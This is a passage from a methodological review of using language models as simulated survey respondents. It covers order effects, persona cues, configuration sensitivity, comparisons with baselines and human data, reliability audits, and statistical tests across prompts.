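When question wording or answer order changes, models' answers often shift in a different direction from people's. People tend to favour early options when they read a list and later ones when they hear it. The models tested by Rupprecht and colleagues favoured the last option even though they received the list as text. That preference could count as a human-like bias, unlike the reactions to typing errors. None of the nine models tested by Tjuatja and colleagues shifted in the same direction as people on all five kinds of change.

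People with firm opinions are less affected by changes to a question. Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relationship between certainty and sensitivity to such changes in models, although some models trained on human feedback showed a weak one.

Williams and colleagues contrast the size of their shift, 0.20, with earlier research that found generally modest order effects in people. This comparison is rough because the human studies used other questions and scales. Tjuatja and colleagues compared only the directions of shifts and did not ask people their altered questions. A proper test would involve asking people and models the same questions in both orders and comparing the shifts question by question.

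The size of the effect also depends on the model. The 0.20 figure comes from a model with under 4 billion parameters, and larger models were more stable in the comparison of extraction methods. None of these order experiments used a frontier model from 2026, so the effect could be much smaller in the best current models.

### Order and identity cues together

No published study appears to test whether answer order has a different effect with names than with labels. The closest study, by Williams and colleagues, makes this comparison between labels and fine-tuning. Its results suggest that how a researcher conveys identity can change how much order matters, but they come from one small model, and fine-tuning is very different from adding a name.

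Ahnert and colleagues reversed the answer options but used only one style of persona prompt for each survey. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had eleven models rate fictional people, such as job applicants, with the rating scale shown in both directions. The descriptions of these people stated their identity outright, so the study does not compare explicit labels with names.

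Many simulations still list the answer options in the same order throughout. Lutz and colleagues did this when they compared names with labels. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which simulates respondents from 28 countries, lists its fixed order as a limitation. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) also keeps the order fixed while studying whether models prefer socially desirable answers. If those answers tend to appear in the same position, a model that favors that position would seem to prefer socially desirable answers.

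The order effect could easily be larger than the known differences between names and labels. The opinion distance between two sets of answers is never smaller than the difference between their averages. A shift of 0.20 in the average therefore means that the answers in the two orders are at least 0.20 apart, and that at least one set is 0.10 or more from the human answers. In the survey test by Lutz and colleagues, replacing labels with names changed opinion distance by 0.010 at most. They used different models, which may have been less sensitive to order, but because they kept the order fixed, their experiment can't show whether reversing the options would have changed how names and labels compared.

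A crossed experiment would need four prompts for each question and group, with the label and the name each tested in both answer orders. If reversing the options moved the answers equally under both cues, the researcher could average the two orders and compare the results. If the answers moved more under names, part of any difference between the cues would come from option order. Adding a paraphrase of each question would double the number of prompts and show whether the comparison also depends on wording.

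## Reanalyses and audits of whole simulations

A simulated survey requires choosing a model, its settings, a persona prompt, a question format and a scoring method. Most of the experiments so far varied one or two of these choices, but researchers have also reanalysed and audited complete configurations. This raises separate questions of reliability and validity. A result is reliable if another reasonable configuration would give the same answer, and valid if that answer is true of people. A model that replies "a lot" to the question about journalists under every prompt is reliable, but its answers contain no information about how groups differ.

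### 252 simulations of the same 85 people

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires for a large psychology dataset. One used six items to measure belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other asked for gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans and was scored as the difference between the two ratings.

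Cummins created 252 configurations by combining nine models with several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort and varying the prompts. The prompts gave either no demographic information, age and gender only, or an extensive profile, and presented the questions all at once, one scale at a time or one item at a time. The table compares each configuration's answers with the real ones, leaving out the few configurations that gave too little usable output.

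| Comparison | People | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with real scores, just-world scale | – | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Rank correlation with real scores, gut feelings | – | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from real distribution, just-world scale | 0.05 (between two halves of the sample) | 0.19 on average |
| Distance from real distribution, gut feelings | 0.03 (between two halves of the sample) | 0.07 on average |
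| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

A social psychologist would probably care most about the last row. Small changes in configuration were enough to make belief in a just world appear strongly related to racial preference, unrelated to it, or related in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 came closest to the human figure at a temperature of 1, with a correlation of 0.24. The correlation was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

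Doing well on one criterion mostly did not predict doing well on another. Configurations that matched the distribution of one scale were not significantly better at matching the other's. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale also tended to match that scale's distribution better, but they made larger errors on the correlation between the scales. A researcher therefore can't assume that the best configuration from an earlier paper will suit a new purpose.

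The human benchmark is imprecise, because with 85 people the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.05 and 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the sample in half, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24, while the simulated correlations were off by a median of 0.26. By this standard, a typical simulation did almost as well as a new sample of about 42 people. But the configuration that most often beat the human half received no demographic information, so it wasn't simulating these people in particular.

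Imprecise human data can't explain why the simulations disagreed with one another, since they all simulated the same 85 people. The randomness of sampled answers doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because the correlations still ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 at a temperature of zero, which removes most of that randomness.

### A published result under 66 configurations

Cummins then returned to the third test in "Out of One, Many", in which GPT-3 reproduced the associations among survey answers. The reanalysis used 500 participants from the same 2016 election survey. It tested 66 configurations, which varied the model (four newer ones), the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt style (three) and the amount of background information (two).

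Thirteen configurations could not complete the task because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. For the other 53, Cummins measured how strongly the simulated answers were associated with one another, then correlated these strengths with those in the human data. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. When Cummins left out gender, age and race as targets, all 66 configurations completed the task, and the range widened to 0.01 to 0.86.

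The highest correlation, 0.84, deserves less weight than the rest. It must have come from a configuration with complete answers for fewer than 100 people, because the highest correlation among configurations with at least 100 was 0.78. The 0.84 configuration also used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, which is high enough to make some models write nonsense. The lowest correlation is harder to dismiss because it came from Llama 3.3 with the original study's interview-style prompt, although with less background information.

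The associations can also have the wrong strength even when the correlation is high. Cummins calculated an average absolute error of 0.08 to 0.19 in the new simulations, compared with 0.05 in the original GPT-3 data. The reanalysis shows that the original result can't be assumed to hold for other models and prompts. It doesn't refute that result, because it didn't include new GPT-3 runs.

### How many cues a comparison needs

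The same problem arises when a researcher compares groups using a single cue. Some of the difference between the simulated groups would appear with any reasonable cue, and some depends on the cue chosen. A standard formula from psychological measurement separates the two:

reliability = V(group) / [V(group) + V(group × cue) / k]

V(group) is the true group variance, which is how much the groups' scores vary after averaging over every cue the researcher would accept. V(group × cue) is the group-by-cue variance, which is how much the groups' positions relative to one another change from cue to cue, and k is the number of cues. The formula leaves out any effect a cue has on all groups equally, because that effect doesn't change the differences between them.

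Suppose the true group variance is 4 and the group-by-cue variance is 8. With one cue, reliability is 4 / (4 + 8) = 0.33, so a third of the variation among the groups' scores would carry over to other cues. Averaging over four cues reduces the group-by-cue variance to 8 / 4 = 2, which raises reliability to 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67.

| Number of cues | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

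The formula assumes that the cues' errors are independent, but similar cues have correlated errors. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, for example, different lists of names for the same race had almost identical effects. Four names may therefore provide little more information than one, and a researcher would need different kinds of cue. But averaging across kinds can combine strong signals with weak ones. If a label produces a gap of 30 points and a name produces 9 because the model barely recognises the group from it, the average of 19.5 understates the effect of a clear signal and overstates that of a weak one.

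Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the cues share. Suppose two groups really differ by 10 points and the model exaggerates the difference by 15 points under every cue. Each cue also adds its own error, so four cues give gaps of 20, 35, 17 and 28, which average 25. The separate errors cancel, but the shared 15 points would remain however many cues were added. The formula counts this shared error as part of the "true" group variance, so reliability can approach 1 while the estimate stays wrong, and only a comparison with human answers can reveal the error.

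### Personas compared with simpler predictions

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated answers with a baseline from the same model without a persona. The study used 31 questions and about 2,600 US respondents from the World Values Survey, for more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Two small open models answered each question with and without eight stated attributes, including age, religion, ethnicity and income.

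| | Random guess | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, exact matches | 27.3% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, exact matches | 27.3% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither change was statistically significant, so giving the models personas brought no clear overall gain. It did not consistently help particular groups either. For Black respondents, exact matches rose from 35.2 to 36.8 percent in Qwen and from 33.7 to 33.9 percent in Llama, but remained lower than for White respondents in both. The largest changes tended to occur in very small groups, such as the four farm owners, where chance alone can change the score substantially. The abstract states that personas significantly reduce performance in many cases, but only a few of the subgroup differences were significant. Taday Morocho and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test reliability, since they ran each prompt once and did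 not try other wordings.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used a harder baseline, a lookup table that predicts a person will give the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. They built it from half of the human data and tested it on the other half. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models answered ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries, with about 100 respondents per question.

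On the US questions, the lookup table was right 58.9 percent of the time. The best model matched it, and a simple regression on the same demographics reached 62.2 percent. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time, while the models were right 17.0 to 24.9 percent of the time when they gave a single answer.

The lookup table has the advantage of using real answers to the question it predicts, and a researcher with a new question would not have those answers. Still, the comparison shows that a figure such as "58 percent accurate" means little without a baseline.

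Chen and colleagues also found that the models' answers depended far more on demographics than real people's answers do. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent in the models' answers. On the US questions, Sonnet 4.6 typically made the gap between the highest and lowest groups 2.3 times its real size, and it picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50 percent of cases. On the international questions, the figures were 2.5 times and 72 percent. Larger models did not exaggerate group differences less.

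Part of this exaggeration may come from the prompt, which asked the model to predict how one specific person would answer. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another agree with a statement, the best guess is "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second. These guesses would turn a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. The models also overstated the role of demographics when they gave a probability for every option, so the request for a single answer doesn't seem to be the only cause.

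The benchmark also includes a small reliability test. Rewriting the list of attributes as a sentence with the same information changed about 9 percent of the two Claude models' answers to the US questions. Repeating the same prompt changed only 1.1 percent of Sonnet's answers and 2.6 percent of Haiku's.

### Repeatable answers that differ from people's

Two audits by the same researchers applied the tests psychologists use to check a questionnaire. In one, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 models completed a 68-item survey on attitudes to change at work, engagement and performance that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered in 2020. Each model simulated the same 100 employees from profiles that stated their gender, age, education, position and other details.

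The audit combined five comparisons between simulated and human responses into one score from 0 to 1. The comparisons covered the distribution of answers, the correlations among items, the consistency of one scale, the link from attitudes through engagement to performance, and differences between demographic groups. The researchers also scored a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that uses no language model and generates artificial respondents by copying how often people choose each answer and how their answers correlate.

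The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886 against the full sample. A copula fitted only to the other 163 employees scored 0.824, and the best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814. The copula, like the lookup table, had access to real answers to the same questions. A simple classifier could still tell every model's respondents from real ones almost perfectly, so a high score didn't mean that the simulated answers looked human.

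The researchers measured test-retest reliability by sending the same 30 profiles to 31 models 20 times each. They used the intraclass correlation, where 1 means repeated answers agree perfectly. The models' scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, and 23 models matched or exceeded a published human figure of 0.78. In several cases, repeatability was a poor guide to accuracy.

| Model | Test-retest reliability | Similarity to people |
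|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.586 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.67 | 0.743 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.60 | 0.777 |

Repeating a prompt is the easiest way to test reliability. When the researchers rewrote the profile as a paragraph and left out two fields, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.51 with the old one. Changing the survey from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times the change between repeated runs.

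The audit's results on group differences were more favourable to simulation than those of the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Changing a simulated employee from a non-manager to a manager moved the scores by 0.49 standard deviations on average, compared with a real difference of 0.46. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44, although the human figure is based on only 15 people with secondary education. Changing gender moved the scores by 0.06, and the real men and women did not differ significantly.

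The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged answers to several items on five- and seven-point scales, so a model could express a slight difference without switching to the opposite answer. They also changed one attribute at a time, while Chen and colleagues compared whole groups on single questions, many about politics or morality. A person's job may also attract fewer stereotypes than their politics or nationality. So a model can exaggerate group differences in one survey and estimate them well in another.

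### Newer models and probability forecasts

In a July 2025 article by Stanford University (2025), the researcher Jacy Anthis predicted that another year of work could improve simulations substantially. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, repeated their audit in October 2026 with eleven newer models, for a total of 47 that write their answers. The newer models had a median score of 0.641, compared with 0.701 for the older ones. The newest release did worse than an earlier one by more than chance would explain in five of ten product lines, and did better in none. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest score of all 47, at 0.510.

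These results show that more capable models do not automatically simulate people better. They are weaker evidence against Anthis's prediction, which was about research on simulation methods, because the audit used the same plain profile prompt as before and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

The score is also imprecise. When the researchers scored every source against the 100 employees alone, other samples of 100 real employees averaged 0.79, and eight models did better than that. With samples of this size, the score can't distinguish the best models from another sample of real employees.

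The second audit also tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of model that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale. The score depends on how researchers convert these probabilities into an answer. With the same probabilities from Jev 1.13, rounding the average gave a score of 0.681, taking the most probable option gave 0.786, and drawing an option at random according to the probabilities gave 0.700.

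When the researchers sent 20 profiles to the decision models again, 89 to 100 percent of the rounded answers stayed the same. Yet every decision model's errors in predicting individuals' answers were 6 to 55 percent larger than those of a forecast that ignored the profile and used the answer frequencies of the other 163 employees. A regression that used the profile beat this forecast by only 1.0 percent.

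If demographics barely predict how a person answers, as that last figure indicates, no simulation based only on demographics can do much better, however good the model is. Poor predictions of individuals are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can estimate a group's average or the gap between two groups, which is what most surveys are for.

### Why simulated experiments do better

The best evidence for simulation comes from experiments in which some participants read a message and others don't. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how samples of Americans would respond in each condition. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real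 ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasts.

GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised all the results. The published version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, notes that GPT-4's training data ended before many of the experiments appeared.

A model can predict treatment effects well and still get subgroup opinions wrong, because an experiment compares the same simulated people under two conditions. In a hypothetical case, a persona prompt makes simulated women 20 points too favourable to a policy, whether or not they see a message about it. This error cancels out when the researcher subtracts one condition from the other to estimate the message's effect, but any error in the gap between women and men remains.

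| | No message | Message | Effect of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real women | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| Real men | 50% | 56% | +6 |
| Simulated women | 80% | 86% | +6 |
| Simulated men | 40% | 46% | +6 |

The simulation predicts the message's effect perfectly, but shows a gap of 40 points between women and men when the real gap is 10.

Other features of experiments also make their effects easier to predict. The message is in the prompt, so the model can read what changed, whereas with a label or name it has to rely on its training for everything about the group. Researchers also average the effect over the whole sample, so errors about particular groups can offset one another. The correlation doesn't reflect the size of the effects, and Cummins notes that Hewitt and colleagues had to reduce the predictions because they were too large.

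The subtraction removes the error only if the error is the same in both conditions. A researcher who asks whether a message persuades Black voters more than White voters is again comparing groups, and a stereotype about how each group reacts would not cancel. The correlation of 0.85 is therefore better evidence for using simulations to choose among messages than for using them to estimate what a minority group thinks.

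### Fixing configurations and testing across prompts

To make simulations more reliable, Cummins advises researchers to state in advance what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with and which criterion counts as success. They should also list the reasonable configurations beforehand and report the results of all of them. Otherwise a researcher could try 66 configurations and publish only the one that reached 0.84. Choosing a configuration in advance prevents this selection, but the chosen configuration can still be a bad one.

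Running several prompts creates a statistical problem, which Helm and Priebe (2026) try to solve in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They asked simulated shoppers to respond to many paraphrases of a message about wanting to buy sneakers, then divided the paraphrases into two sets and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set. Because both sets paraphrased the same message, a sound test at the 5 percent level should find a difference about 5 percent of the time. Two standard tests found a difference more than 80 percent of the time in some conditions.

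Those tests treat each simulated shopper as an independent piece of evidence. But a paraphrase that happens to encourage one shopper tends to encourage the others as well, because the same model plays them all. Adding shoppers then makes the test more confident without adding much information. Helm and Priebe's alternative treats the paraphrases as the evidence:

1. For each paraphrase, calculate the difference between the two messages, averaged over all shoppers.
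2. Average these differences over the paraphrases.
3. Reverse the sign of each paraphrase's difference at random, recalculate the average, and repeat many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

Helm and Priebe built the test for reworded messages, but a similar one could compare two groups across several persona prompts. Suppose six prompts give gaps of 8, 5, 9, 4, 6 and −2 points between simulated women and men, an average of 5. There are 64 ways to assign the signs, and four of them give an average at least that large in either direction, so p is 4/64, or 0.06. Five of the six gaps have the same sign, but the result isn't significant at the usual level. If the last gap were 2 instead of −2, p would be 2/64, or 0.03.

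With only five prompts, the lowest possible value is 2/32, again 0.06. A study with one label and one name therefore has far fewer prompts than the test needs. Helm and Priebe also found that adding paraphrases made real differences easier to detect than repeating the same ones did. But the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models in the same family, so passing the test with one model doesn't establish the result for another. The test also can't detect an exaggeration that all the prompts share.

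### Checking simulations against human data

Of the remedies here, only human validation data address validity directly. Cummins suggests dividing the human sample in two, choosing the best configuration on one half and checking it on the other. A trial of this method gave mixed results. For the two psychological scales, the best configuration's correlation differed from the human one by 0.003 in the first half but by 0.381 in the second. For the election survey, the match with human associations fell only from 0.877 in the first half to 0.804 in the second.

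Sample size probably explains much of the contrast, since the halves contained about 42 people in one case and 250 in the other. This matters for minority groups because a general survey of 500 Americans might include 65 Black respondents, about half of them women, which is too few to choose a configuration for simulating Black women and then test it. Researchers would need to recruit more members of the groups they most hope to simulate, and check that the simulations reproduce the gaps between groups as well as the overall averages.

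The comparison should also include the simple baselines that the audits used, such as the same model without a persona and, where earlier data exist, a lookup table. A persona prompt that doesn't outperform them takes extra work but adds no information about the group.

Cummins asks why a researcher wouldn't simply survey people if a simulation needs this much human data. One answer, proposed in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments*, is to treat a model's predictions as extra measurements within an experiment on real participants. The researcher still has to recruit people, but the predictions no longer have to replace them.
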